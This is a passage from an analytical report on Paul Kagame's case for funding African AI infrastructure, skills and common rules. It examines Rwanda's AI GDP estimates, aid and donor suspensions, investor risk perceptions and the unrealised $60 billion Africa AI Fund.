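# Paul Kagame on financing African AI: investment, aid and partnerships with foreign firms and funders

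## What does Kagame ask governments and investors to pay for?

Paul Kagame has been president of Rwanda, a small country in East Africa, since 2000. He also chairs the board of Smart Africa, an alliance that works on joint digital policy and had 42 African member states by November 2025. He can sign agreements and shape the national budget as Rwanda's president, and he speaks for a much larger market as Smart Africa's chair, though he doesn't control the other members' money. He has used both positions to argue that governments, companies and funders should invest in African AI, starting at the Global AI Summit on Africa ("the Kigali summit"), which Rwanda hosted with the World Economic Forum on 3 and 4 April 2025.

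Among other things, he wants funding for compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A start-up in Kigali can rent these chips over the internet from a cloud provider if its connection is reliable and it can afford the price. In *The National AI Policy* (2023), Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation described access to compute as a challenge for start-ups and industry. It proposed data centres in Rwanda that would serve the region, as well as easier access to foreign cloud services.

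### Four ways to put up the money

In speeches, "investment" can refer to quite different arrangements. A grant is money that the recipient doesn't have to repay. Concessional finance is a broader term for money provided on easier terms than the market offers, typically a low-interest, long-term loan from a government or development bank. Commercial investors want a profit, so they invest where customers can pay. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intended cooperation that usually doesn't oblige either side to spend money.

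For a data centre, a grant might pay to train the engineers, a concessional loan might pay for the power line, and a commercial investor might pay for the building and the chips if there were enough customers. Rwanda already draws on more than one of these sources. *Rwanda Economic Update, April 2025* (2025), Knowledge4Policy's summary of the World Bank's survey of the country, reports that Rwanda continued to rely on foreign direct investment and on concessional borrowing from abroad.

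### Kigali, Conakry, Geneva

At the Kigali summit, Kagame complained that technological development was "concentrated in a few countries" and said that Africa must not end up playing catch-up again. He wanted the continent to return to "the drawing board" for the moment and put solid connectivity in place first. The first of his three priorities for investment was digital infrastructure, because AI is useless without fast, reliable internet and a power supply. The second was the workforce. He said that Africa needs its own data scientists, engineers and cybersecurity experts, then corrected himself and said that Africa has them.

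His last priority, faster continental integration, looks less like something to spend money on. Entrepreneurs had told him how hard it is to scale a product in Africa, and he blamed much of this on "regulatory fragmentation", meaning that firms face different rules in each country. Common rules would let them sell the same product in many countries. Integration would also help African states "accelerate resource mobilization", or raise money faster.

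In November 2025, at the Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea, Kagame returned to the same three needs. He said an "investment deficit in digital infrastructure, skills, and regulatory frameworks" was slowing Africa down, and that the public and private sectors would have to close it together. He added that using existing resources effectively was "even more critical", which applies to African treasuries as much as to foreign investors. He also credited Smart Africa with setting up the Africa AI Council and structuring the Africa AI Fund, the continental pool of money proposed in Kigali.

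In July 2026, Kagame spoke in Geneva at the AI for Good Global Summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. He asked for easier access to "computational power, connectivity, and energy" and said governments and companies should work together on this. On skills, he told educational institutions to keep re-evaluating their courses. He also called for accountability, by which he meant AI governance that builds trust and does not divide countries further. He gave Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre as an example of AI in public use. The centre collects real-time data from across the health system and uses AI to predict disease outbreaks.

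Kagame lists infrastructure, skills and rules, in that order, in all three speeches. In Kigali he wanted the rules to open a bigger market and help raise money, but in Geneva he wanted them to make AI trustworthy. He also put compute, which he had not mentioned in Kigali or Conakry, at the head of the Geneva list.

The bigger change is in his position on connectivity. In July 2025, allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kagame Calls for Urgent Action to Bridge Connectivity Gaps* quoted him calling it "a public good" and saying that the task was to "finish what we have started". A year later in Geneva, he said that bridging the connectivity gap had always been the top priority, "but now, we have to pivot", and then turned to investment in AI. Paul Kagame's website quotes him as saying on the same visit that "connectivity is no longer the end goal", though it was still on his Geneva list.

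Kagame did not put a price on the list in any of the three speeches, or say which items call for grants, which for cheap loans and which for investors who expect a profit. His objections elsewhere to dependence on aid suggest a preference, but he did not state one in these speeches.

### The argument, and two of its premises

Put together, the speeches contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

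1. Africa will have the largest and fastest-growing workforce in the world by 2050, and its young people are already building things with AI.
2. The technology is concentrated in a few countries, so that talent lacks the tools to work with.
3. Fragmented rules stop African firms from growing beyond their home markets.
4. Money spent on infrastructure, skills and common rules would remove these obstacles, and the gains would reach investors as well as Africans. "It will be a win-win for everyone," as Kagame put it in Geneva.

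The conclusion holds only if the gains are large and the workforce gives investors a reason to come, and both assumptions deserve a closer look.

Kagame has given one figure for the size of the gains, saying in Conakry that AI "is expected to contribute 5% to our GDP" in Rwanda alone. He gave no source or date. The closest match is an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey and Rwanda's ICT ministry. allAfrica reported that it valued AI at $589 million, or 6% of GDP, following an investment of $76.5 million in the national AI policy over five years. That would be a return of nearly $8 for each dollar invested. The estimate was already in circulation in May 2023, when The New Times, a Kigali daily, found that at least $1.2 million of the $76.5 million, or about 1.6%, had funding or a place in a budget.

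African Leadership Magazine's *Rwanda AI Revolution Driving 5% GDP Growth* gives 5% instead of 6% but pairs it with the same $589 million, so the two percentages probably share an origin. The percentage may have fallen because the economy grew. $589 million is 6% of a $9.8 billion economy but 5% of an $11.8 billion one, and Rwanda's economy has been growing fast, by 8.9% in 2024 according to the World Bank survey. In June 2026, however, the ministry's permanent secretary, Eraste Rurangwa, was still forecasting up to 6% and $589 million, now by 2030, as Umunota reported in *AI expected to contribute 6% to Rwanda's GDP by 2030* (2026).

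It is harder to tell how the 6% GDP estimate was made. The ministry's published summary of its AI policy contains no GDP estimate, and it lists a market study to forecast AI's economic impact among the work still to be done. According to The New Times' *Experts say data science collaboration key to driving AI adoption in Africa* (2025), ICT minister Paula Ingabire said at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that 6% was within reach even with basic uses of AI, such as early warning systems for farmers and better administrative processes. The estimate seems to add up savings and extra output from each application. If so, it depends heavily on how many farmers and offices the analysts assume will adopt the tools, and none of these reports gives that assumption.

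The sources also disagree on what the $589 million measures. In 2023, The New Times described an "ecosystem" with that potential over five years, while African Leadership Magazine calls it an annual contribution. If it is a five-year total, it is about $118 million a year, or a little over 1% of GDP by the original calculation.

For comparison, *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates how much AI would add to output in different groups of countries over ten years. The paper scales each group's productivity gain by how much of its employment AI can affect, how well prepared its institutions, workers and networks are, and whether it has access to the technology, then feeds the results into a model of the world economy. Output in low-income countries rises by 2.7% in the optimistic case and 0.9% in the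 cautious one, compared with 5.4% and 1.8% in the United States. The gains are smaller mainly because poorer countries are less prepared and more of their people work on farms or in manual jobs, which AI affects less.

A 5% gain would put Rwanda close to the optimistic result for the United States. Even the 2.7% estimate depends on poor countries having unrestricted access to chips and data. When Cerutti and colleagues assumed restrictions, their estimate of productivity growth from AI in those countries halved.

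The Ayre Think Tank, founded by the businessman Calvin Ayre, has since applied IMF scenarios to Rwanda. *Rwanda to gain US$237 million GDP boost if it capitalises on AI* (2026), its release published by RNA News, estimates a gain of $237 million after ten years, with a range from $115 million to $360 million. The top of that range is about three-fifths of the ministry's number. All these estimates could turn out too low, because the IMF model dates from April 2025 and relies on studies of even older AI systems, and the technology has improved a great deal since. But better models would benefit rich countries too, and they don't connect villages or train nurses. Kagame's 5% is best read as what might happen if someone pays for the list. Rurangwa made much the same point when he told Rwandan politicians that the country could not reach the figure "without investing adequately".

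Kagame has better support for the list itself. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, found larger growth effects from AI in countries with stronger digital infrastructure, clearer regulation and a more skilled workforce, which match his three items almost word for word.

### Will investors follow the workforce?

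The promise of Africa's large young population lies around 2050, but anyone deciding where to build a data centre today needs electricity and paying customers, and most of the continent is weak on both. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026), Jane Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that 36% of Africans use the internet, 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, and the continent holds under 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Only 5% of its AI specialists can get the compute they need.

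Rwanda's infrastructure is better than these averages suggest. The Ayre researchers found that 4G networks cover 98.8% of its population and that electricity reaches 72%, and UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) says the country has "robust connectivity". But Ingabire told the Davos audience that while connectivity was at 90%, usage was low because people lacked digital skills and affordable internet. She also said that Rwanda could not meet the energy demand of AI in the short term and was talking to its neighbours in the East African Community about their surplus power.

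On the same panel, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that data centres cost so much that the company builds them where there is demand. He said a $1 billion centre in one East African country would be feasible only if the whole region agreed to use it. This counts against the idea that young workers attract capital by themselves, but it strongly supports Kagame's case for continental integration, because Rwanda alone has too little demand for such a centre.

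Smith also thought that Africa's biggest shortage was data scientists, and that training them costs less than building data centres. That is hard to reconcile with Kagame's "Actually, Africa has them", as is the experience Carl Mabuka described in a New Times column on allAfrica, *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026). Mabuka needed someone in Kigali who could fine-tune a language model (train it further) to sound natural in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. He found two people, and both were booked for the year. This is one man's anecdote, but there is wider evidence of the gap. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used records of how people in different countries use Anthropic's AI models and found that a small group of professionals generates virtually all the value in developing economies. A growing workforce adds little to that value until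 more workers have the skills, the devices and the kind of job in which AI helps.

The workforce is a fair reason to pay for training, and perhaps for software and services that young Africans could build with rented compute, but it gives commercial investors little reason to pay for power lines, which have to come early. Munga cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent falls $68 billion to $100 billion short on infrastructure finance every year, which is more than the entire proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Much of the first money would therefore probably have to be public or concessional, even if Kagame would prefer a different term for it.

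### The AI for Good Global Commission

Since July 2026 Kagame has had a new place to make his case as co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, an ITU initiative. His co-chair is Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026) lists 44 members. By a count of that list, 27 come from companies and eight from national governments, four of them African (Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo). The company members include the heads of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and Amazon, which rents out computing power, along with senior figures from Microsoft, Google and the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere. Anthropic also has a separate agreement with Rwanda.

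The Commission has no power to compel anyone to act. At the launch, Benioff said it was "not a regulatory body" and "not a rulemaking body" but "a conversation", according to *'I Thought I Needed a Break'* by KT Press, a Rwandan outlet. Kagame seems to want more. His website quotes him telling the meeting that the objective "isn't just to have a conversation" and that decisions must turn into practical outcomes. Members meet once a year, study the issues and issue calls to action, and one of their aims is to forge "public-private commitments", according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*, which mentions no fund. The first meeting ended with a call for urgent action on trust, equitable access and real-world uses of AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Axios, in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), had expected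 the group to struggle to agree on concrete goals because governments are so far apart on regulation.

Kagame said in Geneva that the new AI commission needs both governments and companies because "neither public sector nor private sector alone would deliver", according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Success of New Commission on AI Depends on Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). He cited the Broadband Commission, the model for the new body, as evidence. ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, set it up in 2010 with him and the Mexican telecoms magnate Carlos Slim. He said it "actually delivered results", with connectivity rising on every continent, including Africa.

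Munga points out that when the Broadband Commission ended its work in 2025, after more than seventy policy recommendations, it had missed several of its more ambitious targets, above all getting everyone online. Connectivity did rise, but that is weak evidence that the commission was effective, because phone companies had their own reasons to build networks. Munga credits the commission with some lasting projects, such as a scheme to connect schools, but concludes that advocacy does not always get targets met.

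Another worry about the membership is that firms selling chips, cloud services and AI models may well conclude that Africa needs their products if they help decide what it lacks. Munga raises a related concern, that spreading AI through the same few firms may reproduce the concentration it is supposed to fix. Rwanda's government knows the danger, and in September 2026 the prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, set out questions for judging whether a country takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market for it, as Whitehead reported in *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (2026).

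The companies' advice is more than a sales pitch. Smith, whose firm rents out data centre capacity, told the Davos panel that education was the most important infrastructure, though the people it trains do go on to buy cloud services. Kagame also has a practical reason to want these firms involved, since they hold much of the compute he is asking for. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* lists the concentration of compute and data among the questions it will study. Still, if such a body tells a finance minister that the country needs more compute, the minister would do well to get a separate estimate of who will use it and who will pay for the electricity.

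## Why does he speak of investment and partnership instead of aid?

Kagame has explained why he prefers investment to aid mostly in speeches that are not about AI. Between May 2025 and November 2026 he spoke about this at two meetings of the Africa CEO Forum (a business conference), a European Union investment forum in Brussels, a meeting of his own party and a Commonwealth summit. He doesn't seem to have raised AI at any of the five events, though he listed technology among Africa's needs in Brussels and praised social media at the later CEO Forum for giving everyone a voice. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, raised AI at the Commonwealth summit.

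In these speeches, Kagame claims that aid creates dependence, that Africa has assets of its own to trade, and that investors overestimate the risk of putting money there. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. A critic of aid, for example, may still think that a data centre in Kigali is a bad investment.

### Who foots the bill?

Kagame had supported the American aid cuts in February 2025. In Abidjan, Ivory Coast, that May, the journalist Larry Madowo asked him whether he still backed President Trump's approach to Africa. According to the transcript on paulkagame.rw, Kagame thought it "as well" that Trump had acted, if only because it gave Africa another reminder to wake up. He objected to the mindset that "somebody out there is going to foot the bill" for the continent's development, and said this mindset had undermined Africans' own efforts to pay for it.

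Kagame's argument is about incentives. A finance minister who expects a donor to pay for clinics has less reason to push through an unpopular tax, and has no other funding for them when the donor leaves. This can be true even if the clinics are excellent. Kagame mostly blamed African governments, which in his experience agree on reforms at the African Union and then don't carry them out.

Africa as a whole already gets far more money from taxes than from aid. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025), which studies African governance, puts tax revenue at $479.7 billion in 2022 and aid at just under 10% of the combined total from Africa's four main sources of revenue. The poorest countries can rely less on taxes because they have the least to tax.

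At the Global Gateway Forum in Brussels in October 2025, Kagame (2025) said, "A good partnership does not create dependency. It creates value." He said partners should share both risk and reward, and complained that for some people partnership means setting conditions, while for others it means complying with them.

Investment doesn't always involve shared risk. An investor who buys part of a company shares the risk, because they lose money if it fails. But a government that borrows to build a data centre usually owes the money whether or not anyone uses the building. Investment can also create dependence, for instance if a health ministry builds its records around one foreign company's cloud service and can't afford to leave. SAnews' *Global partnerships must empower Africa, not replace dependency* (2025) reports that at the same forum, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, wanted the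 EU's investments structured so that they didn't create new forms of dependency.

Kagame held these views well before Trump's cuts. An undated notice from Rwanda's Ministry of Finance, *Rwanda and Germany sign financing agreement worth 42 million Euros*, includes praise, given at the signing of the aid agreement, for his "ambitious plan" to become independent from donors. The notice probably dates from 2018, since it mentions an October conference to which the German chancellor had invited African leaders.

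### How much aid does Rwanda still receive?

Rwanda still takes a good deal of aid, even though Kagame speaks of investment and partnership. For 2026/27, Rwanda's Ministry of Finance expected 548.3 billion francs in grants from abroad (about $380 million at the October 2025 exchange rate), or 7% of the budget. Foreign loans make up another 25% (*Minister Murangwa Presents Frw 7,796 billion Budget for 2026/27*, 2026).

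Grants to Rwanda are shrinking. According to The New Times' *Kagame explains budget hike amid austerity concerns* (2025), the government budgeted for 621.2 billion francs in grants in 2024/25, about 11% of the total budget, and 585.2 billion the year after, about 8%.

These figures leave out some aid, because donors also pay for projects directly and cheap loans are partly gifts. Using a broader measure, the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation's *Partner Country Snapshot* puts net aid to Rwanda at $1.19 billion in 2019, or 11.9% of national income. That figure is old and can't be compared directly with a share of the budget.

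Kagame says Rwanda is finding other sources of money. He told journalists in July 2025 that when some donors suspended funding, the government "explored areas where we weren't collecting revenue". Tax revenue rose in that year's budget, but planned foreign borrowing rose too, by 648.4 billion francs, eighteen times the fall in grants. That looks partly like replacing grants with loans. The next budget fits his account better, with domestic revenue covering 68% of spending, up from 61%, and less borrowing from abroad.

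He doesn't say that poor countries can do without help. allAfrica's *Don't Diminish Yourselves* (2026) reports that at a July 2026 meeting of his party, the RPF, he acknowledged that development partners still support countries in need but insisted that lasting progress depends on domestic effort. He had said in Abidjan that Africa would still have to bring in partners even if it could do everything itself.

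The concession is important because some spending will never earn an investor a profit. In October 2025 Germany signed an €18 million grant for nutrition programmes, public works and payments to old and disabled people in Rwanda, according to Zawya (2025). AI tools for rural clinics may well be unprofitable too, at least until someone finds a way to charge for them.

### The suspensions over Congo

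By the time Kagame spoke in Abidjan, Rwanda had already lost some of its aid for a reason unrelated to Trump. The United Nations and several Western governments accuse Rwanda of supporting the M23, an armed rebel group that in early 2025 captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Rwanda denies supporting the group.

On 25 February 2025, Britain paused direct financial aid to Rwanda's government, except support for the poorest, and said it would limit trade promotion (*UK Statement on response to the situation in Eastern DRC*). On 4 March, Germany's development ministry suspended new commitments and said it would review existing cooperation (BMZ, *Germany suspends new development funding to Rwanda*, 2025).

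Rwanda moved first with Belgium, suspending development cooperation on 18 February and accusing it of taking sides. Rwanda cut diplomatic ties a month later. allAfrica's *Belgium and Rwanda Restore Diplomatic Ties After 18-Month Rupture* (2026) quotes Rwanda's statement that it would "not be bullied or blackmailed" into compromising its security.

Rwanda's foreign ministry called the British measures "punitive" (Njeru, 2025, *Rwanda condemns UK for sanctions, aid suspension*). It told Germany that a country with its historical responsibility in the region should know better than to apply "one-sided, coercive measures" (*Rwanda Regrets Germany's Politicization of Development Cooperation*). Kagame said in July 2025 that some donors had since reinstated their funds, "maybe" because they had learned the truth about Congo. The New Times did not report which donors he meant.

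Germany's embassy in Kigali explained that the two governments had agreed in principle on Germany's €18 million grant before the suspension, so the grant does not show that relations had improved. In March 2026 the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany and Rwanda* (2026) still cited the suspension and gave no sign that it had ended. Baroness Chapman, a British minister, also gave no sign that the 2025 measures had ended when she referred to them in an April 2026 answer, published in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Winchester asks about involvement of Rwandan army in conflict* (2026). Belgium and Rwanda restored diplomatic relations in September 2026, which could allow their development cooperation to resume, according to Channel Africa's *Rwanda, Belgium restoring relations could allow development cooperation to resume*.

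Britain is permanently cutting much of its aid to Rwanda, whatever happens in Congo. Bond's *FCDO annual report* (2026), an analysis by a network of British charities, shows aid to Rwanda falling from £28 million in 2025/26 to £5 million in 2028/29. Britain is shrinking its whole aid budget to pay for defence, as RNA News' *L'aide britannique au Rwanda sera réduit de 83 %* (2026) explains, and Malawi and Mozambique face even deeper cuts. This is probably the best evidence for Kagame's view of aid, since it shows that donors can leave for reasons unrelated to the recipient.

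The Congo suspensions are harder to use that way. Kagame objects to partners who set conditions, but Britain's condition was progress towards ending an offensive that it blamed on both the M23 and Rwanda's army. A government that pays part of another country's budget can reasonably object to what that country's soldiers do. Kagame was talking about self-reliance long before 2025, but such talk leaves out this objection.

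The dispute has continued since Congo and Rwanda signed an accord in Washington on 4 December 2025. Six days later, the M23 took another city, Uvira, before withdrawing. In an interview allAfrica published a year after the signing (*Accord de Washington*, 2026), Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, acknowledged that the accord had so far achieved little on the ground.

### Assets and the power to say no

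By the time the Africa CEO Forum met in Kigali in May 2026, the United States had also imposed sanctions on Rwanda's army. Asked whether he would yield, Kagame replied that "it costs more to say yes to the wrong thing", according to *It Is Up To Us To Raise Ourselves* (Gasana, 2026). He listed what Africa has to offer, including about 60% of the world's solar potential, many of the minerals needed for batteries and a growing middle class. He complained that the continent was losing its minerals cheaply to buyers who knew what they wanted, and said, "We must be able to say no."

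The best-known summary of the speech is that Africa is "rich in everything except leverage". This is the reporter's wording in Mwasa (2026), *At Africa CEO Forum, Kagame Says Africa Must Stop Waiting for Permission*, but it is fair. Leverage here means being able to turn down a bad offer because a better one is available or because the other side also needs the deal.

Two months later Kagame told his party that Rwandans should work out what they can "bring to the table" before they approach a partner. Even a small country has something of value, he said, and if you simply wait for assistance, you have "reduced yourself to nothing".

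Some evidence suggests that trade gives a country a stronger position than aid does. In 2025 the European Parliament called for the EU to suspend its minerals agreement with Rwanda, but the agreement survived while Britain and Germany held back aid. This one case can't prove much, because the EU also had other reasons to keep talking to Kigali. In October 2025 the EU announced €105 million of new "investments" in Rwanda, according to the European Commission's *EU and Rwanda advance health and refugee initiatives* (2025). Most people would call health and refugee programmes aid, so the EU, like Kagame, prefers to speak of investment.

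Africa's assets, however, belong to more than fifty separate countries. Congo's cobalt gives Rwanda no bargaining power with a chip company. Sunlight is also worth little to a data centre until someone has paid for panels, batteries and power lines. Kagame says Africans must act together, but by his own account in Abidjan they often agree to do so and then don't.

### Do investors overrate African risk?

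At the Commonwealth summit in Antigua and Barbuda on 2 November 2026, Kagame disputed the belief that investments in developing countries are riskier than those in rich ones. "But it is not true. There are risks everywhere," he said, according to allAfrica's *Kagame Says Risk Perception Should Not Hinder Investment in Global South* (2026). He wanted countries to pool resources to reduce the risks, and said that investors should judge a project by whether it is feasible and profitable, whatever its size.

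There are risks everywhere, but that doesn't show they are equally large everywhere. It would help Kagame's case to show that investors charge African borrowers more than the risk justifies, but he offered no figures for this at the summit.

We can test this claim by comparing what lenders charge with what they later lose. Suppose a bank makes 100 one-year loans of $1 million, five borrowers default, and the bank recovers half of what those five owe. To break even, it has to charge a little under three percentage points more than it would on a safe loan. If it charges eight points more, the losses don't explain more than five of those points, which may reflect the bank's uncertainty or prejudice.

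People who share Kagame's view often cite figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's showing that the default record of African infrastructure loans compares well with that of other regions. This is evidence against the idea that lending in Africa is reckless. But the figures cover only projects that got loans, and lenders choose those carefully and often have a government guarantee or a development bank to absorb part of any loss.

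Imagine that 100 projects apply, 20 get loans and one of those defaults. The default rate is 5%, but that doesn't show whether the lenders were right to reject the other 80. If 30% of the rejected projects would have defaulted, the rate for all 100 would have been 25%, and the lenders were right to be cautious. If only 5% of them would have, the lenders turned away dozens of good projects.

Counting defaults also misses some losses. Shareholders can lose everything in a company that has no debt. A data centre that earns Rwandan francs but owes dollars will find its debt harder to repay if the franc falls. Its chips also lose value much faster than a road or a dam, so the record of older infrastructure is a poor guide to its risks.

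Two weeks after the summit, the rating agency S&P kept Rwanda's credit rating at B+, according to Rwanda's Ministry of Finance. That is four steps below investment grade, the level many large funds require. The rating concerns the government's own debt, and Kagame might well call it another example of the perception he is complaining about. But a company thinking of building in Rwanda also has to consider real risks from the war next door, American sanctions on the army and Britain's limits on trade promotion.

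Kagame accepts that governments can make investment safer. He told the Commonwealth panel that sound policies and institutions are "the responsibility of any government", and in Abidjan he said that companies need incentives, laws, security and good governance before they will invest. But this implies that countries without these things are riskier, so the perception of risk he rejects is partly true. He has a stronger case against treating all African countries as equally risky, because an investor who charges every African borrower the same premium will overcharge the well-run ones, among which Kagame would count Rwanda.

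## What became of the $60 billion Africa AI Fund?

Twenty months after African ministers and officials announced the Africa AI Fund in Kigali, it is still only a proposal. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no pledges, payments, manager or legal form. Smart Africa's statement launching the Africa AI Council doesn't mention the fund. Smart Africa may have done unpublished work on it, but anyone trying to raise $60 billion has good reason to publicise the first contribution.

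### Two sentences in a declaration

The fund's official description is two sentences in the statement that ministers and officials signed on 4 April 2025. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the statement in full. According to the first sentence, a $60 billion fund "will be established" using public, private and philanthropic capital, but the sentence doesn't specify who will establish it. The second lists what the fund should pay for: AI infrastructure, the growth of African AI companies, training and research.

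The text leaves unclear whether the $60 billion is the fund's own money or all the investment that a much smaller fund attracts. If every public dollar brought in four private ones, for example, $12 billion of public money would be enough to reach the total. Under the second reading, the organisers could also be tempted to count data centres that companies would have built anyway.

The Declaration has no rules for running the fund. It endorses the Africa AI Council, under a Smart Africa committee that the African Union Commission and the ITU co-chair, but gives the Council no authority over the money. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) nevertheless describes the Council as the body meant to oversee the fund.

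Reports also differ on who signed. The Declaration's text lists 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa as signatories, 54 in all. Of the African Union's 55 member states, only the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara, are missing. The African Union's signature may explain why some reports say that all 55 members endorsed the Declaration. Brookings' *AI is not Africa’s savior* counts only 49 countries, while News Ghana has the right total but wrongly includes Congo. The Declaration was signed in Kigali, so Congo's absence is unsurprising given its dispute with Rwanda over the M23.

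Kagame was less involved in the announcement than his position might suggest. He did not mention the fund or the sum in his speech at the Kigali summit. His ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, was the politician who raised the idea there, and she hoped that countries and their partners would commit to raising money for compute, talent and energy, allAfrica reported. The technology firm Qhala, Smart Africa and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), a technology policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, drafted the announcement together. The Gates Foundation supported the drafting, according to ITWeb's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*.

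Seven months later in Conakry, Kagame credited Smart Africa with "structuring the AI Fund", according to the transcript on his website. He didn't claim that anyone had paid into the fund, and his wording suggests that it was being designed.

### The Council gets its members

Smart Africa announced the Council in Rabat, Morocco, in February 2025 and planned to present its 15 members at the Kigali summit, according to TechAfrica News (2025). It did not present them then. A month after the summit, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) noted in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that little information about the Council had been released and that it had no public agenda.

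Smart Africa's board, chaired by Kagame, formally established the Council in November 2025 and named its 15 members, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven are the ministers responsible for digital policy in Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include managers from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, the Gates Foundation's Africa director and the data scientist Vukosi Marivate. In January 2026 News Ghana still called the Council's structure and authority unclear.

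The Council's job is to make recommendations on six subjects, including investment. Yet none of its members is a finance minister or runs a development bank or pension fund. Such people would have to find most of the $60 billion or vouch for how it was spent.

The Council met in person for the first time in March 2026, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) reported progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships, but nothing about the fund. On 1 December Smart Africa launched another programme, the AI Leaders Collective, with the Digital Impact Alliance. It aims to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

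### Who would pay, and how much?

In December 2025, the African Development Fund, the part of the African Development Bank that lends to 37 low-income countries on easy terms, raised $11 billion for the next three years. This was the most in its 53-year history, according to Semafor's *African Development Bank raises record $11 billion for key fund* (2025). That money has to cover energy, food, infrastructure and trade. The AI fund would be more than five times as large and would serve a single technology.

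The size of the gap depends on the timetable, however, and the Declaration doesn't have one. Spread over ten years, $60 billion is $6 billion a year, about 1.6 times what the African Development Fund raised per year in its record round. Spread over five years, it is $12 billion a year, more than three times what that round raised per year.

News Ghana also points out that the Declaration has no binding formula for contributions and doesn't divide the total between governments, development banks and private investors. If governments provided a third of it, or $20 billion, an equal split among the 52 signatories would be about $385 million each, roughly what Rwanda expects to receive in foreign grants in its whole 2026/27 budget. Rwanda would pay less if contributions depended on the size of each economy, but a few countries such as South Africa, Egypt and Nigeria would then pay most of the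 $20 billion. Either formula would clearly disadvantage some countries, which may be one reason the ministers didn't choose one in Kigali.

Many of these governments have little money to spare. Public debt in Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to African Development Bank figures that News Ghana cites. In May 2025, a Senegalese official said nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit because it wasn't clear how the fund would be governed, and the summit ended without settling that question.

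In the fund's defence, a Moroccan government representative told reporters that organisers had at least costed it, which suggested they were serious. But the Declaration gives only the total, so outsiders can't check the costing. The African Development Fund offers better grounds for optimism, because 23 African countries contributed to its record funding round, 19 of them for the first time. African governments will evidently put money into a shared fund even in hard times, at least when it has a long track record and clear rules.

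The shortage of electricity is harder to dismiss, since about 600 million Africans lack a reliable supply, according to News Ghana. A mid-sized data centre uses as much power as 50,000 homes, according to *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (Gomera, 2025), an essay for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). At the Kigali summit, Chido Munyati of the World Economic Forum said that meeting the continent's current energy demand would take about $400 billion of investment by 2050, allAfrica reported. The entire $60 billion AI fund would cover 15% of that.

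Ingabire had wanted the fund to pay for energy as well as compute, but the Declaration never mentions electricity. Its signatories could still count power lines as "AI infrastructure". A data centre can also help finance a power plant, because it buys large amounts of electricity day and night. This works best where there is already a decent grid, so it would do little for villages without one.

### Is money really what is missing?

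Donald Kaberuka, a former president of the African Development Bank and former finance minister of Rwanda, said at the summit that the world has no shortage of capital for AI. Gomera agrees and thinks the difficulty is intermediation, meaning getting money from investors with a surplus, such as rich countries' pension funds, to African projects that can use it.

A Danish pension fund, for instance, won't spend months studying a $5 million AI project in Kigali. But an intermediary could check 40 such projects, bundle them and offer the pension fund a $200 million investment. Whitehead (2026) makes a similar case in *Africa’s AI Challenge Is No Longer Awareness. It Is Investability*.

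*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed 20 African countries and found that more than half had published or drafted an AI strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or ways to monitor progress. Investors can't do much with a strategy that has no budget. According to News Ghana, African start-ups raised a little over $200 million for AI in two years, and the $60 billion fund would be about 300 times that. Even if most of the fund went into data centres, its managers would struggle to find enough companies to support.

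In November 2026 the African Development Bank warned that Africa was gaining little from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

However, Kaberuka's point applies mainly to projects that can make a profit. Funding offered for little or no return is scarce and getting scarcer. The United States used to be one of the African Development Fund's five largest donors, but in 2025 it withheld nearly $200 million it had promised. Bundling projects won't make a pension fund pay for an AI tool in a rural clinic that charges its patients nothing. A continental fund could still be useful if it paid for unprofitable projects like this one and helped prepare profitable ones for private investors. Preparing projects costs far less than building them, so the fund could start with much less than $60 billion.

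### What a working fund needs

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) studied how to design a fund for AI in poorer countries in *Financing the AI Triad*, a University of Oxford white paper. (The triad is data, algorithms and compute.) They compared nine international funds, including Gavi, which pays for vaccines, and the Green Climate Fund. They chose funds with different purposes because any features the effective ones share might also work for AI. They found five such features, which the Declaration mostly lacks.

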